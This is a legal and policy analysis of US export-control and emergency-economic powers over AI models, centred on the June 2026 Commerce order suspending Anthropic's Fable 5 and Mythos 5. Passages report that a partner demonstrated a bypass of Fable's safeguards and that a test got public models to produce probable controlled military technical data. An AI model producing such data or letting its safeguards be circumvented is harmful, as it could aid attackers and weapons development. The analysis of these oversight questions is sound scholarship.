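Until 2025, the government controlled AI exports mainly by restricting chips. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to model weights. Its AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold used in Biden's 2023 reporting requirements. A group of computers performing a billion billion operations a second would need more than three years to do that much work.

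The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Companies could not send covered weights to the lowest tier, which consisted of arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the top tier, a group of close US allies, could store the weights, and their data centres had to meet strict standards for computer security, physical security and staff vetting.

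The rule exempted published weights, so a developer could break it by keeping weights in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, yet could take the same weights outside the rule by publishing them. The rule's threshold used the computing power that went into a model as a rough guide to what the model could do, but a better training method can produce a more dangerous model without exceeding the threshold.

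Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS had only said it would not enforce the rule, although many accounts treat the announcement as the rule's end. BIS did not formally remove the entry on weights until 19 November 2026.

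The control list therefore still contained an entry for weights when the government acted against Anthropic in June 2026. But officials could hardly have relied on that entry after promising for more than a year not to enforce it, and it would not have covered customers who never received the weights.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities. The company offered Mythos to selected organisations and added safeguards to Fable so that it could release Fable to the public. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview before Fable's release in June and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

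At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

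Bloomberg published the is-informed letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the two provisions the letter cited.

The first was section 744.22 of the regulations, which restricts exports for military intelligence purposes in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and the letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models served. An is-informed letter under this section might have supported a ban on serving Chinese intelligence agencies, but it is hard to see how it could cover a software developer in Canada.

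The second was a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls and lists, as an example, informing a company that it needs a licence, which helps the government. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies, so Anthropic could have asked whether officials had put either model through that process.

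The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account, which came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the result as making a cyber weapon operable, and presented the order as a last resort.

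Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. It said the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

In both accounts, somebody got around a safeguard. The accounts differ on how much this helped an attacker who could already use other models, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge. It also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, objects that if advanced cyber capabilities justified the order, officials should have sent letters to other developers too. Officials could reply that they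 had evidence about only one product, but that reply would be weak if the same flaws were easy to find with rival models.

On 26 June the government relaxed the order, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

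In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

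The order had required Anthropic only to deny foreigners access to two models. By withdrawing it, the government obtained promises that also covered later models, without having to defend its legal theory in court.

### Are model weights controlled technology?

Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than anything else about an AI model, because the weights are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay also accepts that giving somebody access to the weights is probably a release. If BIS controls a model's weights, a company would need a licence to copy them to a data centre in a restricted country, and might need one before letting a foreign employee work with them.

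Such a control would not affect ordinary customers, because the weights stay on the company's servers, but it would heavily affect staff. Rozenshtein points out that it could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and over time make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad.

A company might argue that its foreign employees can handle the weights without a licence. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and the company could say that weights are similar because a computer runs them and people cannot read them. The government would answer that the Biden administration had classified weights as technology, and that people who work with weights usually also learn about the model's architecture and training. Even if the company won, it would still need a licence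 to send controlled weights abroad, because the rule on sending software abroad covers every form of it.

Since November 2026 the control list has had no specific entry for weights. BIS could write a new one or send another letter. A letter about weights alone would be easier to defend than the June order, at least if it named recipients or countries that the cited rule covers.

Whether a company needs a licence to publish weights is harder to settle. The regulations favour the company's argument that weights posted on a public website are published and so no longer covered. They list such posting as a way of publishing and do not generally require permission beforehand. The government could still argue that the weights were unpublished until they were posted, so the company needed a licence first.

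BIS can make exceptions, though. The regulations still control certain computer files for making guns even after somebody posts them online, and BIS could try to write a similar exception for weights. The courts would then face a First Amendment question like the one they considered in the 1990s over encryption software.

### Can a model's answers be exports?

A foreign user does not need the weights if the model will supply the controlled information in its answers. Khawam and Schnabel argue that existing law clearly covers such answers. The definitions of technology and of military technical data depend on what the information is for and do not mention who or what produced it. A missile guidance design would therefore need the same licence whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

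The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models would produce controlled technical data, with help from an expert on the arms regulations. It asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers used plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. They did not build anything from the answers, so they showed that models can produce plausible technical data but not that the data would work.

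Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter in such a case is usually the company that developed the model and provides the service. The user is the recipient. The company decides what safeguards to install and whom to serve, and because civil liability is strict, it can be liable even if a user tricks the model.

The exclusion for published information covers many of a model's answers, such as those that repeat a public textbook. But if the model combines scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, the design may be new controlled technology, much as Judge Warren reasoned in the *Progressive* case. Giving that design to one customer in a private answer does not publish it.

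Compliance is very difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and whether a company may share it also depends on who receives it and where. A company might need no licence to send something to a Canadian in Canada, but might need one to show it to a South African in the United States, and might not be allowed to send it to a Russian in Russia. A model that answers questions in seconds does not reliably identify controlled information or the recipient's nationality and location. A company could block whole technical subjects, but that would also block many legitimate uses in research and engineering.

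Khawam and Schnabel recommend concentrating on the most sensitive fields and not expecting safeguards to work every time. They also want the government to consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information. For foreign employees using unreleased models, they suggest technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Such a plan might include logging what employees ask a model, screening staff and limiting who can use particular systems.

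This theory could justify some controls on Fable and Mythos. The control list already covers technology for developing software that breaks into computers, and a model's answer that helped someone build such software could be an export. But the list excludes information shared to report or fix flaws. Anthropic says the demonstration amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, so the exclusion might have covered the answers.

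The June letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help somebody make. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend such a broad ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop dangerous answers. That defence depends on facts that Anthropic and the government disputed.

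### Is using a model remotely an export?

The order could cover every foreign user only if using the model counts as exporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export law. When a customer in Toronto asks a question, the weights stay where they are, and only the text of the question and answer crosses the border.

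The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is probably not a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that a brief look at an item does not necessarily release its technology, and that theoretical or potential access does not either. The technology has to be revealed, and a person using Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, BIS began trying to apply export rules to the modern internet in 2009.

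The government's best reply is that developers can copy a model's abilities by using its answers. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this. Remote use might therefore give a rival much of what it would have gained from the weights.

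The essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, although the process is slow and difficult. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with a model a controlled release.

The comparison is persuasive for an ordinary customer who asks a few questions a day, but less so for a foreign developer that sends millions to deliberately extract the model's capabilities. Even then, the developer builds a new model and never receives the original weights. A government worried about distillation could limit how many questions suspicious accounts may ask, without barring every foreigner.

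The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, since so many people used Fable. This defence is weaker because the public could use the model but never received a copy of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument. If remote use does not release a model's technology, then letting millions of people use the model does not publish that technology.

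In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives the government's broader case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This argument explains why Congress might want such a power. But the law controls exports and releases, and using an item does not count as either just because the item is dangerous.

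Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal framework at least "facially plausible" because the regulations cover intangible technology and let BIS act by letter. But he thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, since the government has not traditionally applied the controls to foreigners who use American software over the internet. The Harvard essay also doubts this, the weakest part of the order. It was written with access to the provisions the government cited, which made the government's case look worse.

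A separate part of the regulations restricts services that Americans provide to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, even when nothing is exported. BIS could use it to stop an AI company from serving such an agency in China. It would not justify a ban on all foreign customers, or on the company's foreign staff.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, suing the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its development team included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not regain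 ground lost to competitors during the suspension.

Legion asked the court to set the order aside and to block its enforcement while the case proceeds. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers granted by the Export Control Reform Act and the main emergency economic powers statute, and that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

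The government withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling appears to have been reported. Because the order Legion wanted the court to set aside is no longer in force, a judge could treat the dispute as moot. Legion could answer that Lutnick expressly left open the possibility of new restrictions. Legion would also have to overcome the limits Congress has placed on court review of export decisions.

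Anthropic's decision to negotiate was understandable. It got its models back in 18 days, and a lawsuit might have taken much longer. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggests that other companies consider the same approach. But if every company negotiates, no court will decide whether remote use is an export, and the government can threaten the next company with the same untested theory.

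### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill that the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), would settle part of the question. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it regulates exports, issue licences for it and punish violations. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, adds that the government would have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

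The House bill's supporters were mainly concerned about chips, because a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may be able to rent time on one in a foreign data centre. But the bill covers software and technology as well as goods, so it could also apply to a model that foreigners use over the internet. BIS would first have to place the model under export controls, through an entry on the list or an is-informed letter.

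Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since the House thought new legislation was necessary. The vote is only modest evidence, because one chamber's action in 2026 cannot show what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about what the law already covers. BIS's own position is better evidence, because the agency had treated cloud services as outside its rules for years before it sent the June letter.

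Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, criticises the Senate text for defining cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A law limited to rented computing power might not cover a company that only sells answers from its own model.

Neither version had become law by early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The package includes wording, backed by McCormick, on Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. If Congress passes only that wording, the law on foreigners' use of American models may remain as uncertain as it was in June.

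BIS now restricts some remote use of chips under existing law. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The licence requirement applies to the shipment of the chips, so BIS does not have to call the remote use an export. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The same approach would not work well against a developer that runs its model on chips in the United States, because neither the chips nor the weights leave the country.

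### How a rule about foreigners affects Americans

Although the June order did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans, it had that effect because the company could not separate them from everyone else in 90 minutes. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that customers registered with an email address and were not asked for their nationality. Anthropic could use internet addresses to estimate users' locations, but people can easily disguise their location. Location is also the wrong test, since a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco is a foreign national and an American on holiday in Toronto is not.

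Business customers made the problem worse because an American company might hold one account that employees of many nationalities used. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, who could no longer use the models in their work.

A company that had already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality. If other developers do the same, a future order may disrupt service for fewer Americans. That would also make such orders easier for the government to use, because fewer domestic customers would complain.

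Export controls are much less useful for keeping research secret. They don't stop an American researcher from explaining a training method to another American or taking it to an American competitor. Once someone lawfully publishes the method, foreigners can read it too. A secrecy order can forbid disclosure even to other Americans.

The R Street Institute notes that the June order did not prevent an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. Forwarding an answer that contained controlled technology could itself be an unlicensed export, but the government would have to discover the message and prove what it contained.

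A control on research could still slow the spread of that research by disrupting the teams that do it. Foreign nationals are a large part of the AI workforce in important technical fields. A company that could not discuss a method with them might divide its teams by nationality, leave some employees out of its best projects, or wait for licences. The company would face this disruption even if no foreign government had ever tried to obtain the method.

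### The example company under export controls

The example company can publish its training method under present export rules, because they do not cover published information. If BIS sent an is-informed letter about the method before the company published it, the company would probably need a licence to tell foreign colleagues about later improvements, though it could not take back what they already knew. If it then published the whole method on an open website, it could claim the exclusion for published information, but publishing while the letter was in force would be a serious risk.

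The company could copy its weights to a data centre in most friendly countries without a licence unless another entry on the control list covered them. The government would have its strongest case under the entries on software and technology for breaking into computers, because the model can find flaws. The company would reply that it built a general-purpose model and that finding flaws is only one of its uses. The government could end that argument for the time being by sending a letter naming the weights, and the company would then have to decide at once which of its foreign researchers could continue working on the model.

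If BIS sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its service, the company would have a strong argument that remote use is not an export. The argument would be even stronger if the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries. But the company would still have to choose, as Anthropic did, between obeying immediately and risking a penalty for every foreign customer it continued to serve. Unless it knew its customers' nationalities, obeying would probably mean shutting the service down for Americans too.

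## What could emergency economic powers do to a domestic AI company?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president prohibit dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It covers payments, investments and services as well as exports, so the government could cut an AI company off from foreign customers even if using a model remotely does not count as an export. The act gives the president little power over dealings between Americans. It also exempts information, which may include much of what an AI model produces.

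Congress passed IEEPA in 1977. Presidents had previously relied on a 1917 wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, and a House committee complained that they had turned that law into something Congress never intended. By 2024, IEEPA was the only or main basis for 65 of the 71 national emergencies that presidents had declared since 1976, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

### From a declared emergency to a prohibition

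To use the powers in the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. A dangerous model built in California does not obviously qualify, so the government would have to point to a danger from abroad, such as foreign hackers who use the model or foreign spies who want to steal it.

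The president can then act on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and on transactions involving such property. Courts have read those words broadly. In *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld an order freezing the assets of a Texas charity that the Treasury had linked to Hamas. The charity argued that Hamas had no legally enforceable interest in its money, but the court held that the Act did not require one.

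The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section lists what the president may do with property in which there is a foreign interest: investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit. An order might prohibit an AI company from selling access in a particular country, or nullify its contract with a foreign investor. The foreign-interest requirement also applies to "compel," so the section does not give the president a general power to demand a model. The president can also require detailed reports on the transactions the Act covers.

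The most familiar measure is a blocking order, which freezes property. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell, move or use the property without a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. Americans may not do business with a person whose property is blocked. The Treasury treats a company as blocked if blocked people own half or more of it.

Confiscation is a separate power, and it would not allow a president to take an American company's model weights. The president can use it only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only against foreigners who took part or helped. President George W. Bush used it in March 2003 to take frozen Iraqi government funds.

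A company that violates an order risks a civil penalty of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Obeying in good faith protects the company from liability, so customers could not sue it for cutting them off. If the company challenges the order, the government may show the judge classified evidence that the company cannot see.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The president can end it sooner, and so can Congress, by passing a joint resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The first emergency under the Act, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in force, as are dozens of others.

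### The uses closest to AI

In May 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over information technology from "foreign adversaries". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Info Tech Import Review and Restriction Procedures Updated* explains that the Commerce Department may prohibit transactions in technology from companies that such adversaries own, control or have jurisdiction over, if the risk to national security is too great. The department's permanent procedures took effect on 4 February 2025, according to Law360's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025). Trump continued the emergency in the Federal Register's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026). The department could use this power to stop an American AI company from buying Chinese servers, or perhaps from building on a Chinese model. The power is poorly suited to restricting an American model because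 the order was designed to keep foreign technology out.

The Treasury's sanctions on Russia come closer to controlling remote access. They prohibit Americans from providing certain cloud services to people in Russia, including services for business-management and industrial-design software. The sanctions apply to the service itself, so the Treasury did not have to show that the customer received a copy of the software. A mid-2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats these sanctions as current.

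In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. The rule would also have let the commerce secretary prohibit or restrict service to customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The proposal relied on a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks, which President Trump renewed in March 2026. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump had by then revoked the Biden order that called for the reports on AI training, and no final version of the rule appears to have followed.

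President Biden ordered limits on American investment abroad under IEEPA in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. The rules prohibit some American investments in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and require investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress passed a law that gives the programme its own statutory basis and directs the Treasury to write new rules. An American AI developer would have to consider these limits before buying a stake in a Chinese developer, but they do not restrict foreign investment in the American company.

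In 2024, the Institute for Law & AI suggested that the president might use these powers more ambitiously, by requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad and foreign developers to take safety measures before selling in the United States. This would create a partial licensing system without a new law from Congress.

### The exemption for information

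In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", directly or indirectly. The government had been seizing books and magazines from embargoed countries and restricting how Americans could pay for materials from Cuba. The exemption is called the Berman Amendment after its sponsor, Representative Howard Berman. In 1994 Congress extended it to information in any format or medium, and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to its list of examples, which already included publications, films and photographs. A separate exemption, in IEEPA since 1977, covers personal communications that do not involve a transfer of anything of value.

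The most important tests of these exemptions came in 2020, when President Trump used the Order 13873 emergency against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department barred American companies from carrying the apps in their app stores or providing the hosting and network services that kept them running.

TikTok sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols blocked the first prohibition on 27 September, hours before it was due to take effect, and the rest in December. The government argued that it was regulating only business deals between companies. Nichols looked instead at its stated goals of keeping Americans' data from reaching China and Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. In a memorandum, the government had described the data as including text, images,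 video and audio. Nichols concluded that the prohibitions probably regulated informational materials indirectly.

Nichols distinguished this from an order that burdens information only as a side effect. He suggested that the government might be able to shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs alongside its newspapers. But it could not use IEEPA to shut the newspaper down to stop Russian propaganda, even by acting only against its banks or ink suppliers.

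A federal judge in Pennsylvania had already blocked the TikTok prohibitions in October in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by the app's users. The judge relied on the effect of the prohibitions, which would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from sharing material on the app.

Nichols also found that the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily by not considering whether to wait while another part of the government negotiated a sale of TikTok's American business. The sale might have removed the danger. An AI company could make a similar argument if officials banned its service without considering whether the company could fix a safeguard or close suspicious accounts.

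WeChat's users won on different grounds. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the ban because it raised serious First Amendment questions. For many Chinese speakers in the United States, the app was effectively their only means of communication. Beeler accepted that the government had a significant interest in national security, but found little evidence that banning WeChat for everyone would serve it. She said the government could have taken narrower steps, such as barring the app from official devices. She was not persuaded that the ban exceeded the authority granted by IEEPA, but the users had based that argument on the exemption for personal communications, not the one for informational materials.

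AI customers would find Beeler's First Amendment reasoning harder to use, because someone who loses access to one model can usually switch to another. All three rulings were also preliminary, and President Biden revoked the orders against both apps in June 2021, before any appeals court decided whether the judges were right.

### Are a model's answers or weights exempt?

There is a good argument that a model's answers are informational materials, since they are mostly text and images. Legion LegalTech made this argument about Fable and its answers in its lawsuit over the June 2026 order. The government could cite a Treasury regulation that excludes materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. An AI model writes its answer only after the customer asks, so the regulation might exclude nearly everything it produces. Nichols refused to rely on this regulation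 in the TikTok case. He thought it went too far because a rule about services can be an indirect way of controlling information.

Under Nichols's approach, much would depend on how the government described the danger. If it wanted to stop foreigners from learning how to break into computer networks, it would be targeting information, and the exemption would probably apply. If it wanted to stop them from having the model break into networks itself, it could say it was targeting an activity, like the drug smuggling in Nichols's example. A company would do better under the Pennsylvania judge's approach, because a ban would end millions of harmless conversations whatever the government's purpose.

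The exemption for personal communications is less promising. The government argued that TikTok's messages involved a transfer of value because the company profited from carrying them. Nichols replied that only value passing between the participants counts. But an AI company is itself a participant, and its paying customers give it something of value. The exemption might cover free users if a court accepted that a conversation with a model is a personal communication.

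The Institute for Law & AI considers the law on weights uncertain. A company could argue that weights are a file of numbers and therefore "information", whatever the format. The government would reply that recipients don't read weights to learn something but run them, much as they would run a machine. The company's argument is therefore weaker for weights than for answers.

Congress also excluded some export-controlled materials from the exemption, but it defined them by citing two sections of an older export law that it repealed in 2018. The government could argue that the current export law replaces those sections, and a company could reply that Congress never said so.

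### What the tariff ruling means for AI

The leading case on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is now the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including one of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

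The government relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Congress delegates that power explicitly. The government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. No president had previously used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the law's nearly 50 years.

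In the six-justice majority, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented.

The government can argue that the ruling hardly affects controls on AI. A ban on selling access to foreign customers is not a tax, and "prohibit" is one of the verbs in the Act. Roberts wrote that the verbs cover "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which describes an American developer with customers abroad. He also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine did not decide how the doctrine might apply to other powers involving foreign affairs,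 where the president has some constitutional authority.

An AI company would stress that six justices refused to read an extraordinary power into a general word, even during a declared emergency. Presidents have used IEEPA to cut off particular foreign countries, groups and people, but not to decide which American products are safe enough to sell. Requiring safety evaluations for every subscription sold abroad would therefore be new in much the same way as the tariffs were, especially if the real purpose was to control releases at home.

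A company has a weaker argument than the government over a ban on serving a hostile country, but a stronger one over a general licensing system. Even a company with a strong case might have to wait for relief. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). TikTok did not have to wait, because the court acted before the ban began.

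### Emergency control of communications

In a war or national emergency, section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, even if no foreign interest is involved. According to the Institute for Law & AI, such a device must be suitable as a navigational aid from more than five miles away. The government could argue that computers qualify because they emit radiation and some AI systems can help with navigation. But Congress was evidently concerned with equipment whose signals could guide enemy aircraft or ships, and data centres do not work that way. The institute doubts that courts would accept the argument and says no president has ever used the power.

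Another part of the section covers facilities for "wire communication", but only during a war or threat of war. It fits an AI service somewhat better because the company sends its answers over cables. A court would still have to accept that a data center running a model is a communications facility, even though it mainly does computing.

### The example company under emergency powers

If all the example company's investors and customers are American, IEEPA gives the government very little power over it. The president could block any shares owned by its researchers who are foreign nationals, but that would not give the government control of the weights or prevent a release to Americans.

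If the company has foreign customers, the president could prohibit it from serving them, perhaps under the existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The government would not have to prove that remote use is an export. The company could argue that the model's answers are informational materials, and its case would be stronger if the order covered all foreign customers rather than a narrower group such as suspected hackers. Complying with the order could also disrupt service for Americans, as the June order did.

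Suppose instead that a foreign fund owns 10 percent of the company. A blocking order would stop the fund from selling or voting its shares, but the company could keep operating. The government might cite the broad reading of "any interest" in the *Holy Land* case to claim that the stake gives the fund an interest in everything the company owns, including the weights. The company would answer that owning shares does not make a shareholder an owner of the company's property. It could also argue that nearly every large American company has some foreign shareholders, so the government's reading would turn a law about foreign threats into a power over most of the economy. After *Learning Resources*, a court would probably want clearer language from Congress before accepting that reading.

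If blocked investors owned half or more of the company, the Treasury would treat the company itself as blocked. The company could then not pay its staff, rent computers or serve customers without a licence.

These powers would not help the government keep the training method secret. The Berman Amendment exempts publications by name, which covers a research paper, and the Act does not stop one American from explaining the method to another. To stop the company from publishing its weights for free, the government would have to argue both that the weights are not informational materials and that giving them away involves property in which a foreigner has an interest.

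## When does voluntary review become control over releases?

Voluntary review becomes control over releases when companies take part because they expect punishment if they refuse. The US government's review of frontier models is voluntary on paper, so a developer may release a model without it. But OpenAI limited a release in June 2026 because officials asked it to, and in October a Pentagon official endorsed export controls as a way to keep AI companies in line. Officials may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment forbids them to suppress speech with threats. No court appears to have applied that rule to the release of an AI model.

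### What Executive Order 14409 created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for reviewing models.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Because the process is classified, a developer may not know in advance what the threshold is. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

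The framework lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order doesn't limit how long access may stay restricted to those partners, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than 30 days to serve ordinary customers.

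Section 3(c) of the order includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing or releasing models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company under pressure to delay a release could not sue for breach of the disclaimer and would have to rely on a statute or the Constitution.

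The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models for testing before and after release. It also warns that, under the new scheme, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and the federal systems that store the answers could attract attackers.

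### The unpublished framework

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. Tucker (2026) reported that week, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers were also criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

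The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears to have remained unpublished in early December.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, since publishing who makes a decision, how long it may take and how a developer can object would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer network.

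*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites sources who say the Commerce Department manages the reviews and has already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same department issued the June export order against Anthropic. A developer that declines a review is therefore refusing a department that can restrict its product by letter.

### How releases went

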